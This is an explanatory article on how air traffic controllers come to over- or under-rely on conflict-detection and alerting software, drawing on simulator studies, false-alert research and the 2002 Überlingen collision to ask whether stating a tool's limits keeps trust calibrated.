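# Overreliance on automation in air traffic control, and whether stating an AI tool's limits prevents it

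## How controllers work with decision-support tools, and what overreliance means

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft on the ground and in the air to keep them a safe distance apart and avoid needless delay. Software has helped them for decades. It warns of aircraft that are getting too close, predicts such encounters many minutes ahead and, more recently, recommends what to do about them, but the controller still decides. Overreliance means following or depending on such software more than its reliability in the situation justifies. The usual remedy is to tell controllers, in manuals and in training, what the software cannot do.

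### Separation, and the time there is to keep it

A controller manages a block of airspace called a sector or, in an airport tower, the runways and taxiways. Sectors range from a few cubic miles around the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*. The controller repeatedly checks each aircraft's position, altitude and speed on a display, works out where the aircraft are heading, and radios instructions and clearances (permission to fly a certain route or altitude) to the pilots. The pilot reads each message back while the controller listens for errors. The controller then watches the display to check that the aircraft complies. Meanwhile, other aircraft enter and leave the sector.

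All this is meant to maintain separation, the minimum horizontal or vertical distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rulebook for US controllers, generally requires 3 nautical miles near airports and 5 miles en route, with more behind large aircraft, whose wakes can destabilize smaller ones. *Vertical Separation Minima*, a training text for controllers, gives the usual vertical minimum as 1,000 feet up to an altitude of about 41,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that. Aircraft need only one of the two kinds of separation, so one may cross directly over another if the vertical gap is large enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and the two aircraft may still be a hundred miles apart when someone detects it.

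How long a controller has to decide depends on the job. Tower controllers may have only seconds. The FAA allows landing aircraft to follow each other at 2.5 miles on some final approaches, if aircraft there take no more than 50 seconds, on average, to clear the runway. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft flies 2.5 miles in 64 seconds, so one that is slow to leave the runway quickly uses up the margin. Approach controllers, who line up the arrivals, work a few minutes ahead. En route controllers handle aircraft at cruising height and can often plan ten or twenty minutes ahead. They need that time because two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 miles a minute and would cover the five-mile minimum separation in about 19 seconds.

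Traffic flow management is a different occupation from air traffic control. Traffic managers plan routes and departure times from minutes to hours ahead so that no part of the airspace is overloaded, but they do not separate aircraft. Their mistakes first cause delays or an overfull sector, which a controller then has to handle.

### What the tools do, from two minutes ahead to several hours

A decision-support tool, in the broad sense, is software that detects, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision. The tools differ most obviously in how far ahead they predict.

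Collision warnings cover the shortest time span. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, describes the standard version, short-term conflict alert, as giving up to two minutes' warning. The software takes aircraft positions and altitudes from radar and flags a pair of aircraft when their predicted paths meet a set of rules. Engineers write those rules and tune them separately for different volumes of airspace. Two minutes leaves little time, because the controller has to notice the alert, understand the situation, choose a remedy, transmit it and hear the read-back, and the crew has to manoeuvre the aircraft. Earlier alerts would help, but they would also produce more unwanted ones. EUROCONTROL separates these into false alerts, where nothing needs attention (a radar reflection, for example), and nuisance alerts, where the software has applied its rules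 correctly but the controller has no use for the warning. Because tuning has to balance early warning against unwanted alerts, EUROCONTROL warns providers in its guidelines not to expect timely alerts in every situation that matters.

Medium-term conflict detection predicts conflicts further ahead, typically about 20 minutes. *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)*, an article in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes a procedure in which the software notifies the planning controller, the member of the sector team who works ahead of the one talking to pilots. The planning controller assesses the predicted conflict and decides whether to act or just monitor it. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* covers the American equivalent, which controllers call a conflict probe. The probe computes a trajectory for every aircraft from its flight plan, the forecast winds, the performance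 of the aircraft type and radar tracking, and then compares the trajectories. Controllers can also come up with a change of route or altitude themselves and use the software to check whether it would create a new conflict.

Tools that supply solutions are newer. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes the current aids at its Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic, as limited to detecting conflicts. The planned successor would propose the best solutions and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out on its own. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that a French aviation university and Airbus Defence and Space have used a test room to try out an AI assistant for resolving conflicts, as part of a European research project called JARVIS.

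Flow tools forecast furthest ahead. They predict where demand will exceed capacity and help managers reroute or delay flights in time. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes the FAA's SMART, which uses AI and roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather.

The older tools, the collision warning and the conflict probe, use explicit rules and calculated trajectories. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, is used mostly in newer tools. Scientific American reports that engineers have tested one such tool for control towers, named Aimee, at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi airport. It monitors the airfield through cameras and flags possible conflicts to the controller. Machine learning makes a tool's limits harder to write down. Engineers can work out many of a rule-based tool's failures in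 advance from its inputs and thresholds, but they have to find most of a trained tool's failures by testing, and they may not find them all.

EUROCONTROL uses "decision support tool" more narrowly, leaving out collision warnings because they exist purely for safety. Planners must ignore these warnings when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take, and controllers should work as if they were not there. A conflict probe, by contrast, is partly there to let the same controller handle more aircraft. Some dependence on it is therefore part of the plan, and a controller who refused to depend on it at all might not keep up with the traffic.

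### Who decides

With a human in the loop, nothing the tool proposes takes effect until a person accepts it. On the ten-level scale in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), this covers levels 1 to 5. The computer offers no help at level 1, suggests a single course of action at level 4, and carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the human approves. At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and from level 7 upwards it acts first and may or may not report afterwards. The controllers' international federation, IFATCA, wants to stay at or below level 5, and insists in a working paper that controllers remain the final authority in operational decisions (IFATCA, 2026).

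The main reason to keep a person in that position is that the tool can fail. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) argued that no designer can foresee everything that will happen in a complex airspace, so a human has to monitor the automation and step in when it fails. But in 1998 the Council listed the weaknesses controllers share with other skilled operators, and the first was monitoring for rare, unexpected events. A good tool's failures are such events, and they become rarer as the tool improves, so controllers are left with a task that people do badly.

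### One pair of aircraft, several ways to go wrong

Suppose that two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet and 480 knots, one flying north and the other east, on tracks that cross at right angles. The northbound aircraft is 15 minutes from the crossing point and the eastbound one 16 minutes. The conflict probe calculates that they will pass 5.7 miles apart at the closest. That is legal, so it shows no alert. But the wind behind the eastbound aircraft is about 15 knots stronger than the forecast. This aircraft will reach the crossing half a minute early, and the two will in fact pass less than 3 miles apart. (A real probe also uses radar tracking and would probably correct itself at some point; assume that this one does so too late.)

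The radar display shows the eastbound aircraft's ground speed of 495 knots throughout, and a controller who projected the two tracks forward would see the problem. A controller who instead takes the empty alert list to mean that no aircraft are converging is showing automation bias, the tendency to use a tool's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Complacency means checking the tool, or the raw data behind it, less often than the tool's reliability warrants. Perhaps this controller used to glance at the crossing every minute and, after months of correct predictions, now does so every five. The two habits overlap a good deal in practice, and either can lead to an omission error, in which the controller misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. The collision warning may still go off, but with two minutes or less to spare.

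In a second version of this example, the forecast is right, the eastbound aircraft is half a minute closer to the crossing from the start, and the probe flags the conflict. A resolution tool recommends that the eastbound aircraft descend to 33,000 feet. A colleague has just cleared a third aircraft to that altitude by radio but has not yet entered the change into the system, so the tool's calculation leaves it out. (The FAA requires sector teams to make such entries promptly.) The radar display shows the third aircraft levelling off at 33,000 feet, right where the eastbound one would go. A controller who accepts the recommendation anyway makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it.

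Keeping a human in the loop gives some protection in the second story, because the controller has to approve the descent and may check for conflicts first. It gives none in the first story, because the tool proposed nothing for the controller to approve. A conflict probe steers the controller's attention towards some pairs of aircraft and away from others even if it never issues an instruction, and the approval step comes too late to undo that.

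### When reliance is justified

A controller need not check everything. Fifteen aircraft in a sector make 105 pairs. A controller can dismiss most of them at a glance because the aircraft are far apart or at different heights, but nobody can project every remaining pair by hand while also talking to the pilots. Relying on a conflict probe is justified when it is used in the conditions it was built for and is nearly always right in them. How much checking it still needs depends on how often it fails in the situation at hand, how serious a failure would be, and what the controller would otherwise do with the time.

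The opposite fault is disuse, which is ignoring a good tool. If the probe had correctly flagged the crossing pair but the controller had dismissed the alert because no conflict had followed last week's alerts, the same loss of separation would have resulted. EUROCONTROL's guidelines state that neither mistrust nor complacency is desirable. Calibrated trust lies between the two, rising and falling with the tool's actual reliability in each kind of situation. A controller with calibrated trust would leave the crossing pair to the probe on a day of steady, well-forecast winds, but would project the tracks by eye when pilots keep reporting winds that do not match the forecast.

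Overreliance is therefore hard to see from outside. A controller who accepts a correct recommendation without checking it gets the same result as one who checks, so a good safety record does not show that people are checking. The difference becomes visible only when the tool fails. "If you start depending on automation, you lower your guard," Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and flying instructor, told Scientific American. That is plausible, but a manager cannot use it to identify which controllers have lowered their guard, or to judge whether they were wrong to do so in a given case.

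People need to know when a tool fails if they are to trust it according to the situation. A statement of limits is meant to tell them, through a written or taught account of what the tool is for, the conditions in which it works, how it fails and what it leaves to the operator. EUROCONTROL's primary goal for training on collision warnings is that controllers learn where the alert will work and, "more importantly", where it will not work so well, as with sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. The FAA includes limits on its conflict probe in its rules for controllers. They may not use the probe's graphic display for radar separation or treat a predicted position as a radar position. If forecast wind data are missing, they are to continue with "appropriate recognition that alert and trajectory data may be affected".

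That last rule would have done little for the two airliners, because their wind data were wrong, not missing. It also doesn't specify whether a controller who has recognised the problem should check every crossing pair or only the close ones, or how often. A controller can know a true statement of the tool's limits by heart and still look in the same places during the fifteen minutes that matter. A statement can also make people distrust the tool in general and stop acting on its correct alerts, which would replace overreliance with disuse. The question is whether telling people about a tool's limits and training them on those limits can keep their reliance justified, so that they catch more of its errors and still follow it when it is right.

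## Simulator experiments in which a conflict-detection tool misses a conflict

Simulators let researchers compare how controllers perform with and without a conflict-detection tool. Researchers give controllers similar traffic in both conditions, make the tool miss a conflict, and record who notices it. Real operations don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun a shift without the software after a loss of separation to see whether the controller would have noticed the conflict unaided. Safety records also don't show whether controllers still check their software.

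### Controllers did worse with the aid than without it

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) report two such experiments with experienced controllers at full performance level, meaning certified for every position in their area. The traffic followed a concept called Free Flight, which they describe as follows. Pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take primary responsibility for staying apart. Controllers would manage traffic flow and intervene only if separation fell below a certain value. The participants therefore spent much of their time watching aircraft whose routes they had not chosen.

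An aid pointed out conflicts between pairs of aircraft. In the first experiment it was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second it was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better by hand than with the aid.

The radar display showed the aircraft with or without the aid, but controllers looked in different places. Metzger's dissertation on three simulations with professional controllers, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), used eye-movement recordings to explain why detection was worse with an unreliable aid than without one. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), summarises the eye-movement evidence as showing that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often. Such recordings may understate the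 problem, because people can look at something without taking it in. Li's Hong Kong Polytechnic University thesis on alerts that controllers fail to notice criticises earlier methods for overlooking this.

Free Flight makes the result harder to apply to present-day control rooms. A controller who issues every clearance knows where the aircraft are going, and does part of the search for conflicts while planning the clearances. A Free Flight controller has to get nearly all of this information from the display. Parasuraman and Metzger (2005), in *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, note that controllers in earlier simulations had trouble detecting Free Flight conflicts in time without automation. Unaided performance was therefore a low baseline, and controllers with the faulty aid still did worse. With ordinary traffic, controllers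 would probably do better in both conditions, and the gap might be smaller. The comparison is also based on a single conflict, which is enough to show that the effect can occur among professionals but is a poor basis for estimating its size.

The effect may grow as the software takes over more work. General Aviation News (2009) reports an experiment in which the researcher Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had worked with more of it were less able to detect collisions. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* defines it as being less able to take over a task by hand after the automation fails than people who were doing it by hand all along.

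### An aid that misses one conflict in three

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared a faulty aid that tended to miss conflicts with one that tended to raise false alarms. The controllers worked with mixed traffic, in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. They detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than they did manually. Their performance dropped significantly with an imperfect aid, with a marginal trend towards worse performance when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms.

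The controllers also felt more confident about working without automation when their aid was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they had evidently noticed its mistakes. Their performance still dropped, which is a first reason to doubt that knowing a tool can err is enough to prevent overreliance.

The same two researchers published another study of controllers in 2010. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues used its results in *Separation Management* (2012), an FAA technical note, to calculate how much each of two kinds of aid helped certified controllers compared with working by hand. One aid flagged 67% of the conflicts with no false alarms. The other flagged all of them, but a quarter of its alerts were false. The note expresses the gain as the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a scale on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The gain was 0.49 with the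 aid that flagged every conflict, which was statistically significant. It was 0.07 with the aid that missed a third of them, which was not.

The second aid could still have done harm, because an average can combine a gain on some conflicts with a loss on others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that controllers detect 80% of all conflicts by hand, and that with the aid they detect 95% of the two thirds that it flags. If their overall score is still 80%, they must be detecting only 50% of the conflicts it misses. The aid would then have made them much worse at finding the conflicts for which they are the only safeguard.

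Rein and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies in aviation, driving, baggage screening and other fields to estimate how reliable an aid has to be before people perform better with it than without it. They put this break-even point at 65% correct, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. All the comparisons in which an aid made people perform worse came from two studies by one research group, and without those two studies there would be no break-even point.

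They also restricted the analysis to studies whose participants had met the aid's errors in training or at least knew that it was imperfect, so the figure of 65% is not evidence about people who believe that their tool is always right. The figure can help a buyer judge whether an aid helps overall, but a tool far above the break-even point can still leave its users unprepared for its rare misses. The review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives reasons to expect high reliability to make them less prepared.

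### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. A controller can examine only a few things at once, and searching for conflicts takes repeated looks at many pairs of aircraft. If the tool is reliable, nearly every look just confirms what the alert list already showed. Meanwhile, a pilot who is waiting for a clearance will call again. The controller gradually spends less time on the search and more on the pilots, usually without deciding to. Because the tool is nearly always right, nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit.

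In this account, other work matters because it takes up the attention that the tool has freed. Suppose that radio calls, coordination with other sectors and data entry take 40 seconds of each minute, and projecting the doubtful pairs takes another 15, which leaves the controller five seconds to spare. Then thunderstorms build up, pilots ask to fly around them, and the other work grows to 55 seconds, making 70 seconds of work in every minute. Without a tool, the controller would have to keep some pilots waiting or ask for help, because nobody else is looking for conflicts. If there is a tool, the easiest thing to do is cut the projection from 15 seconds to 5, and the sector will still seem to run well.

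An experiment in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) supports the claim that competing work is a necessary part of the explanation. The participants, who were not pilots or controllers, did three tasks at once on a simplified flight simulator: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, managing fuel, and watching engine gauges for malfunctions. Automation monitored the gauges, and participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. Its reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

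Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about four fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, so complacency did not take months of trouble-free service to develop. In a second experiment, participants had only to monitor the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

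The second result shows that the misses weren't due to an inability to read the gauges or recognize a malfunction, because people could find the malfunction when they had nothing else to attend to. A manager who tests controllers in a quiet exercise may therefore overestimate how well they would spot a missed conflict in busy traffic. The first result suggests that people keep checking an aid when its performance varies, but settle into a routine when its performance is steady. Rein and colleagues left the experiment out of their analysis because it compared different kinds of automation and had no sufficiently comparable condition without automation. It therefore doesn't show whether the participants would have done better without an aid.

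Time pressure makes infrequent checking more dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a missed conflict is visible on the radar display for twelve minutes before it is too late to act comfortably, and each look at the pair gives the controller an even chance of noticing it. A controller who looks once a minute gets twelve looks and misses the conflict one time in 4,096. One who looks every five minutes gets two looks and misses it one time in four. If the conflict is visible for only five minutes, perhaps because an aircraft has just changed altitude, the frequent checker misses it one time in 32 and the infrequent checker one time in two. Real looks are less independent, because a controller who has judged a pair safe once may well do so again. This makes the figures for the frequent checker too optimistic but hardly changes the figure for a controller who gets only one look.

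It would be convenient if complacency were a beginner's fault. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. There is a plausible reason for that. Years of work make a controller better at recognising a conflict when looking at it, but they also supply thousands of further occasions on which the tool was right. (Practice that includes deliberate failures is another matter, which later experiments on training address.)

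Even so, professional controllers do not follow software indiscriminately. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, ran simulator experiments with controllers from Maastricht, whose centre is developing an airspace where automation would handle the simple flights and people the complex ones. In the first experiment, the controllers chose which flights to hand over to the automation and mostly ignored the software's suggestions. In a later one, they preferred an allocation based on how flights interact with each other to a simpler one based on traffic flows.

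Ignoring advice in this way is evidence against the idea that experienced controllers automatically follow recommendations on a screen. But when a tool misses a conflict, it gives the controller no advice to reject, and the same person might well resist advice and yet rely too much on an empty alert list. Missed conflicts are also more relevant to the tools now in service. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at the British air traffic provider NATS, states that no system in operation anywhere automates controllers' decision-making.

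### What fifty shifts can teach

The aids in these experiments failed far more often than a conflict probe does in service. FAA engineers tested the agency's own probe on about 17,000 encounters built from recorded traffic around Washington. According to Rein and colleagues, the probe had almost no complete misses, so the engineers counted late alerts instead. This reliability makes missed conflicts rarer, but it also makes it nearly impossible for controllers to learn about them from their own work.

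Suppose a tool misses 1 conflict in 1,000 and a controller meets 20 conflicts per shift. Over 50 shifts, the controller meets 1,000 conflicts, and the tool misses one of them on average. The probability that it flags all 1,000 is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. More than a third of controllers would therefore work 50 shifts, a good part of a year, without the tool missing a conflict.

A perfect tool would catch all 1,000 conflicts, but so could a tool worse than the one assumed here. If the real rate were 1 miss in 400, about 8% of controllers would still see no misses in 50 shifts. A controller can use experience to rule out a bad tool fairly quickly, but would need far too long to tell a good tool from a nearly perfect one.

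About 26% of controllers would instead encounter two or more misses in their 50 shifts and might come to trust the tool too little. These errors would balance out across the workforce if everybody noticed every miss, but controllers who have stopped checking also stop seeing the evidence. Many missed conflicts pass without consequence, for instance because one of the aircraft turns or descends for another reason before the two get close, so only someone who was watching would know that the tool had failed. If controllers notice just half of the misses, the share who see none in 50 shifts rises from 37% to 61%. Experience alone therefore leads controllers to trust the tool too much, especially those who already check least.

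The organisation as a whole is better placed than any one controller to learn how the tool fails. If 100 controllers work each day and meet 2,000 conflicts between them, the tool misses two of these on average. A centre that recorded and investigated these misses could learn more about the tool in a month than most of its controllers would in several years. This is perhaps the best argument for a statement of limits, because it can tell each controller about failures that happened to others.

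Controllers already do some of this informally. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic control work in the United Kingdom, describes trust in technology as having "contours", with regions of higher and lower trust. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers learn from their own experience and from colleagues which "edge cases" call for a check. They draw on their knowledge of how a tool works, compare its output with that of other tools, and are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. One boundary between higher and lower trust is easy to state, because the conflict-detection tools in the study base their predictions on the clearances controllers have issued.

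The field evidence is much more favourable than the simulator evidence, but the two are less contradictory than they look. Field researchers see how controllers handle limits they know about, while the planted failure in the simulator tests how they handle one they don't expect. A controller who checks carefully whenever a colleague has just changed a clearance may still never check an ordinary crossing pair with routine flight plans. The field evidence suggests that a rule can work for known edge cases if it points to a recognisable situation, but it is less reassuring about misses with no visible warning sign.

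### When it is reasonable not to check

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything all the time, so it makes sense to look most often where trouble is most likely or most serious. A very reliable tool then needs only occasional checks, and even a person who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. On this view, to show complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked and then show that the participant checked less.

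The objection has some merit. Suppose a controller controls traffic for six hours per shift and makes a full independent search for conflicts every two minutes, taking 15 seconds each time. These searches take 45 minutes per shift, or 37.5 hours over the 50 shifts in which the tool misses one conflict on average. The collision warning might have detected that conflict anyway, and the controller could have spent the time helping pilots.

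Controllers who check less when using a tool can still be safer overall. Suppose an unaided controller overlooks 20 conflicts in 1,000. If a tool flags 999 of every 1,000 conflicts, a controller who responds to every alert but would overlook the unflagged conflict half the time overlooks an average of 0.5 per 1,000, a fortyfold improvement. Someone who looked only at the unflagged conflict would see the controller's miss rate rise from 2% to 50% and might want to remove the tool, which would be a bad mistake.

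Parasuraman and Manzey accept much of this. Their definition of complacency requires that the operator check less often than some standard or optimal rate, and that this observably affect performance. But the optimal rate for an air traffic controller is hard to determine. de Rooij drew flowcharts of how controllers detect and resolve conflicts and tried to measure which paths through them demand the most effort. This was difficult because controllers, like other experts, take shortcuts and do several things in parallel. If researchers cannot easily tell how much work a proper check involves, they will have trouble calculating how many checks are worth making.

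By this standard, Metzger and Parasuraman did not show that the controllers divided their attention badly. They did show that an imperfect aid can make detection worse, which matters to anyone relying on the controller as a backup. The case for complacency is stronger in the 1993 experiment. Even the better of the two constant-reliability systems missed one malfunction in eight, which is hardly a negligible risk, yet participants caught only a third of the misses. However, they also had other tasks, and overlooking a gauge endangered no one, so the best strategy is still debatable.

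A better reply for air traffic control, where misses are rare, is that controllers cannot learn how often the tool fails from 50 shifts or even several hundred. The rational rate of checking depends on that failure rate, so controllers may be choosing sensibly based on a wrong estimate. Even an accurate overall rate would be the wrong one to use if failures cluster.

Suppose that badly forecast winds affect one shift in 50, and that the tool misses 1 conflict in 25 on those shifts and 1 in 5,000 on all others. The overall rate is again about 1 miss in 1,000, but 80% of the misses now occur in 2% of the shifts. Light checking is right on 49 shifts out of 50, but it is not defensible on a shift with badly forecast winds, when the tool will miss an average of 0.8 conflicts.

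A general warning that the tool can fail would not help this controller much. The controller might check a bit more on every shift, but most of that checking would be wasted, and it would probably fade as the tool kept being right. A sign that distinguished the fiftieth shift from the other 49 would help, but the controller would still have to find time for extra checks while pilots are calling.

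## Collision warnings in service: false alarms and the Überlingen accident

The simulator experiments tested missed conflicts, but in service controllers see far more false alarms, which are collision warnings about aircraft in no danger. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed the radar tracks around 495 collision warnings (called conflict alerts in the United States) at US en route centres. They classed 45% of the alerts as false, ranging from 28% at one centre to 58% at another.

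They wanted to know whether this causes a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers who have seen many false alerts respond late to a true one or ignore it. That would be disuse, and stating the tool's limits could encourage it by giving controllers an official reason to doubt an alert.

### Why good software still produces many false alerts

Suppose the software checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are about to lose separation. If it detects 99% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pairs, it produces about 10 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 9% of its alerts are true, even though it classifies 99% of the pairs correctly.

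Better detection would hardly help. Even if the software found all ten conflicts, only 9% of its alerts would be true. The false-alarm rate has to fall a long way. At 0.08%, the software would produce 8 false alerts alongside its 10 true ones, close to the 45% share of false alerts that Wickens and colleagues found. A controller who finds that nearly half of all alerts are false may therefore be using software that is wrong about fewer than one harmless pair in a thousand.

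The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common real conflicts are. With the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, 29% of alerts are false where 20 pairs in 10,000 are in conflict, and 57% are false where only 6 are. Identical software could produce almost the whole range that Wickens and colleagues observed, although the centres may also have differed in other ways. Controllers help keep real conflicts rare by resolving most of them long before the last two minutes. The better they do this, the larger the share of alerts that will be false.

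Engineers can make the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more conflicts. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false alerts in the first example from 100 to 10 and the detection rate from 99% to 80%. Now 8 of 18 alerts are true, which controllers would surely welcome. But they would also have to find two of the ten conflicts without help, and the simulator experiments give little reason to think they would be ready to.

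### What controllers did about the alerts

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by Wickens and colleagues, covers 497 alerts at five facilities. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Losses of separation were not associated with the rate of false alerts either. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, so they were evidently finding many conflicts themselves without waiting for the software.

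Only five centres were compared, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The radar tracks also show only whether an aircraft changed its path, so a controller who examined an alert and rightly left both aircraft alone would count as not having responded.

One finding was that controllers relied on the alert more, but complied with it less, when a conflict was hard to visualise. In this research, reliance means treating the alert's silence as a sign that all is well, and compliance means acting when it goes off. Depending more on the software for the aircraft pairs that are hardest to judge by eye may be sensible if the software is better at judging them, but a miss would be especially dangerous there. Wickens and colleagues suggested modifying the alert to deal with such conflicts.

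Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, counted how often controllers did not respond. The FAA had requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers examined software data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts from 5 en route and 17 terminal facilities, the latter being those that handle traffic near airports. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route alerts or 44% of the terminal ones, yet none of these cases involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft separated. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. (Wickens commented on the FAA team's analyses, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

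Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. This is much higher than 45% because it covers all nuisance alerts, including true warnings of conflicts that the controller was already resolving. A year later, in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), the same team put the figure for en route alerts at 62%, the same as the share of alerts that got no response. A manual that told controllers "most alerts are false" would be correct by only some of these measures.

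The FAA team wanted the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because the alerts interrupt other work and may desensitise controllers. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the software substantially. Their evidence on desensitisation is stronger, since they compared centres with different rates of false alerts, while the FAA team inferred the danger from how common nuisance alerts were. The interruptions are a problem whether or not the alerts desensitise controllers.

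False alerts may put other users off more easily. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots use an alert to help them watch for traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task that resembled flying. As false alerts became more common, the students followed the alerts less and did better at the tracking task. The controllers may have resisted this effect because they already knew the traffic and could quickly tell whether an alert mattered, which is harder for a novice with a second task.

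### When nobody is warned because the alert is off

False alerts also lead people to turn warnings off. In *Tactical Conflict Detection in Terminal Airspace*, Tang, Robinson and Denery report that the American conflict alert is often inhibited or degraded in areas where it produces many false alerts. An extreme case makes the temptation easy to understand. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), Diack, Blundell and Li report that a system for upper airspace in West Africa generated 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, and that expert reviewers judged 313 of them false.

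Controllers can also suppress individual alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended that suppression work like a snooze button, with the alert returning automatically if the situation meets further criteria. Without such a feature, an empty alert list may mean either that no aircraft are about to conflict or that the software has stopped warning about some aircraft.

This ambiguity lasted for part of one night at the Zurich control centre. On 1 July 2002, while the centre's visual conflict alert was out of action for maintenance, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. Zurich was controlling both aircraft because the Swiss provider was responsible for that part of German airspace. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described the accident in *Investigation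 Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

### What the Zurich controller knew

Technicians were rearranging the centre's sectors that night. At 21:13 UTC (23:13 local time), the workstations switched to a fallback mode, and by 21:18 the main radar computer no longer supplied the picture on the controller's screen. The work affected four things the controller would normally take for granted.

| What changed | State during the work | What the written notices covered | What the controller knew |
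|---|---|---|---|
| Visual conflict alert | Off | Fallback mode, but not the loss of the alert | Did not know that it was off |
| Automatic matching of radar targets to flight plans | Off | Fallback mode, but not the loss of matching | Lost an aircraft's call sign from the display and tried to restore it by hand |
| Direct telephone lines to other control units | Off from 21:23 to 21:34:37 | Nothing | Agreed to the shutdown after first refusing |
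| Minimum horizontal separation | 7 miles instead of 5 | Nothing, though the centre's manual gave the rule | Remembered the rule |

The controller coped with the changes he could see, had been told about or remembered from the manual. A missing call sign leaves a gap on the display, but when an alert is missing, the display looks the same as it does when no aircraft are in conflict. The system did not show that the alert was unavailable.

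The notices were poor. Two official instructions described the new sectors and the procedures to follow after the work. A separate memorandum listed the affected systems and told controllers that they would have to work in fallback mode, but did not explain what that meant. The BFU found that most of the Zurich controllers it interviewed were not fully familiar with what they lost in fallback mode, and the centre did not regularly train them in it.

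Neither of the two night-shift controllers had read the notices, although the roster allowed ten minutes a day for this. The outgoing supervisor told them in general terms that technical work would take place. The system manager, who looked after the equipment, also briefed them orally but did not explain what disconnecting the main computer would do.

The BFU found that the controller was not aware of the loss of the visual alert, but wrote in its summary of the analysis that he remembered only later that fallback mode had no visual alert. If he had never known this, he needed training, but if he knew and did not think of it, he needed a reminder at the time, and another line in the manual would have done little good.

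His other assumptions were also reasonable but wrong. He thought that the system manager's shift had ended and that he had to take over those duties, but another system manager was on duty. He mistook a specialist whom management had assigned to support him for another technician. He also thought he could handle the traffic alone, as controllers at Zurich usually did at night.

### Would a better notice have prevented the collision?

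The visual alert would probably have given the controller enough time to act. According to the BFU, it would have appeared on both of his screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. To maintain separation, he needed to tell the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49, about three quarters of a minute after the alert would have appeared. He gave the instruction at 21:34:49, a minute too late, and the aircraft collided 43 seconds later.

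But a notice could only have told the controller that the alert was off. He would still have had to act on that knowledge, for example by searching the display more often or asking his colleague to stay. The BFU thought that a controller who knew might plan more conservatively. It also concluded that clear and explicit information would have helped the controllers estimate the risks and prepare. This gives some support for stating limits, but it is an untestable judgement about what people might have done.

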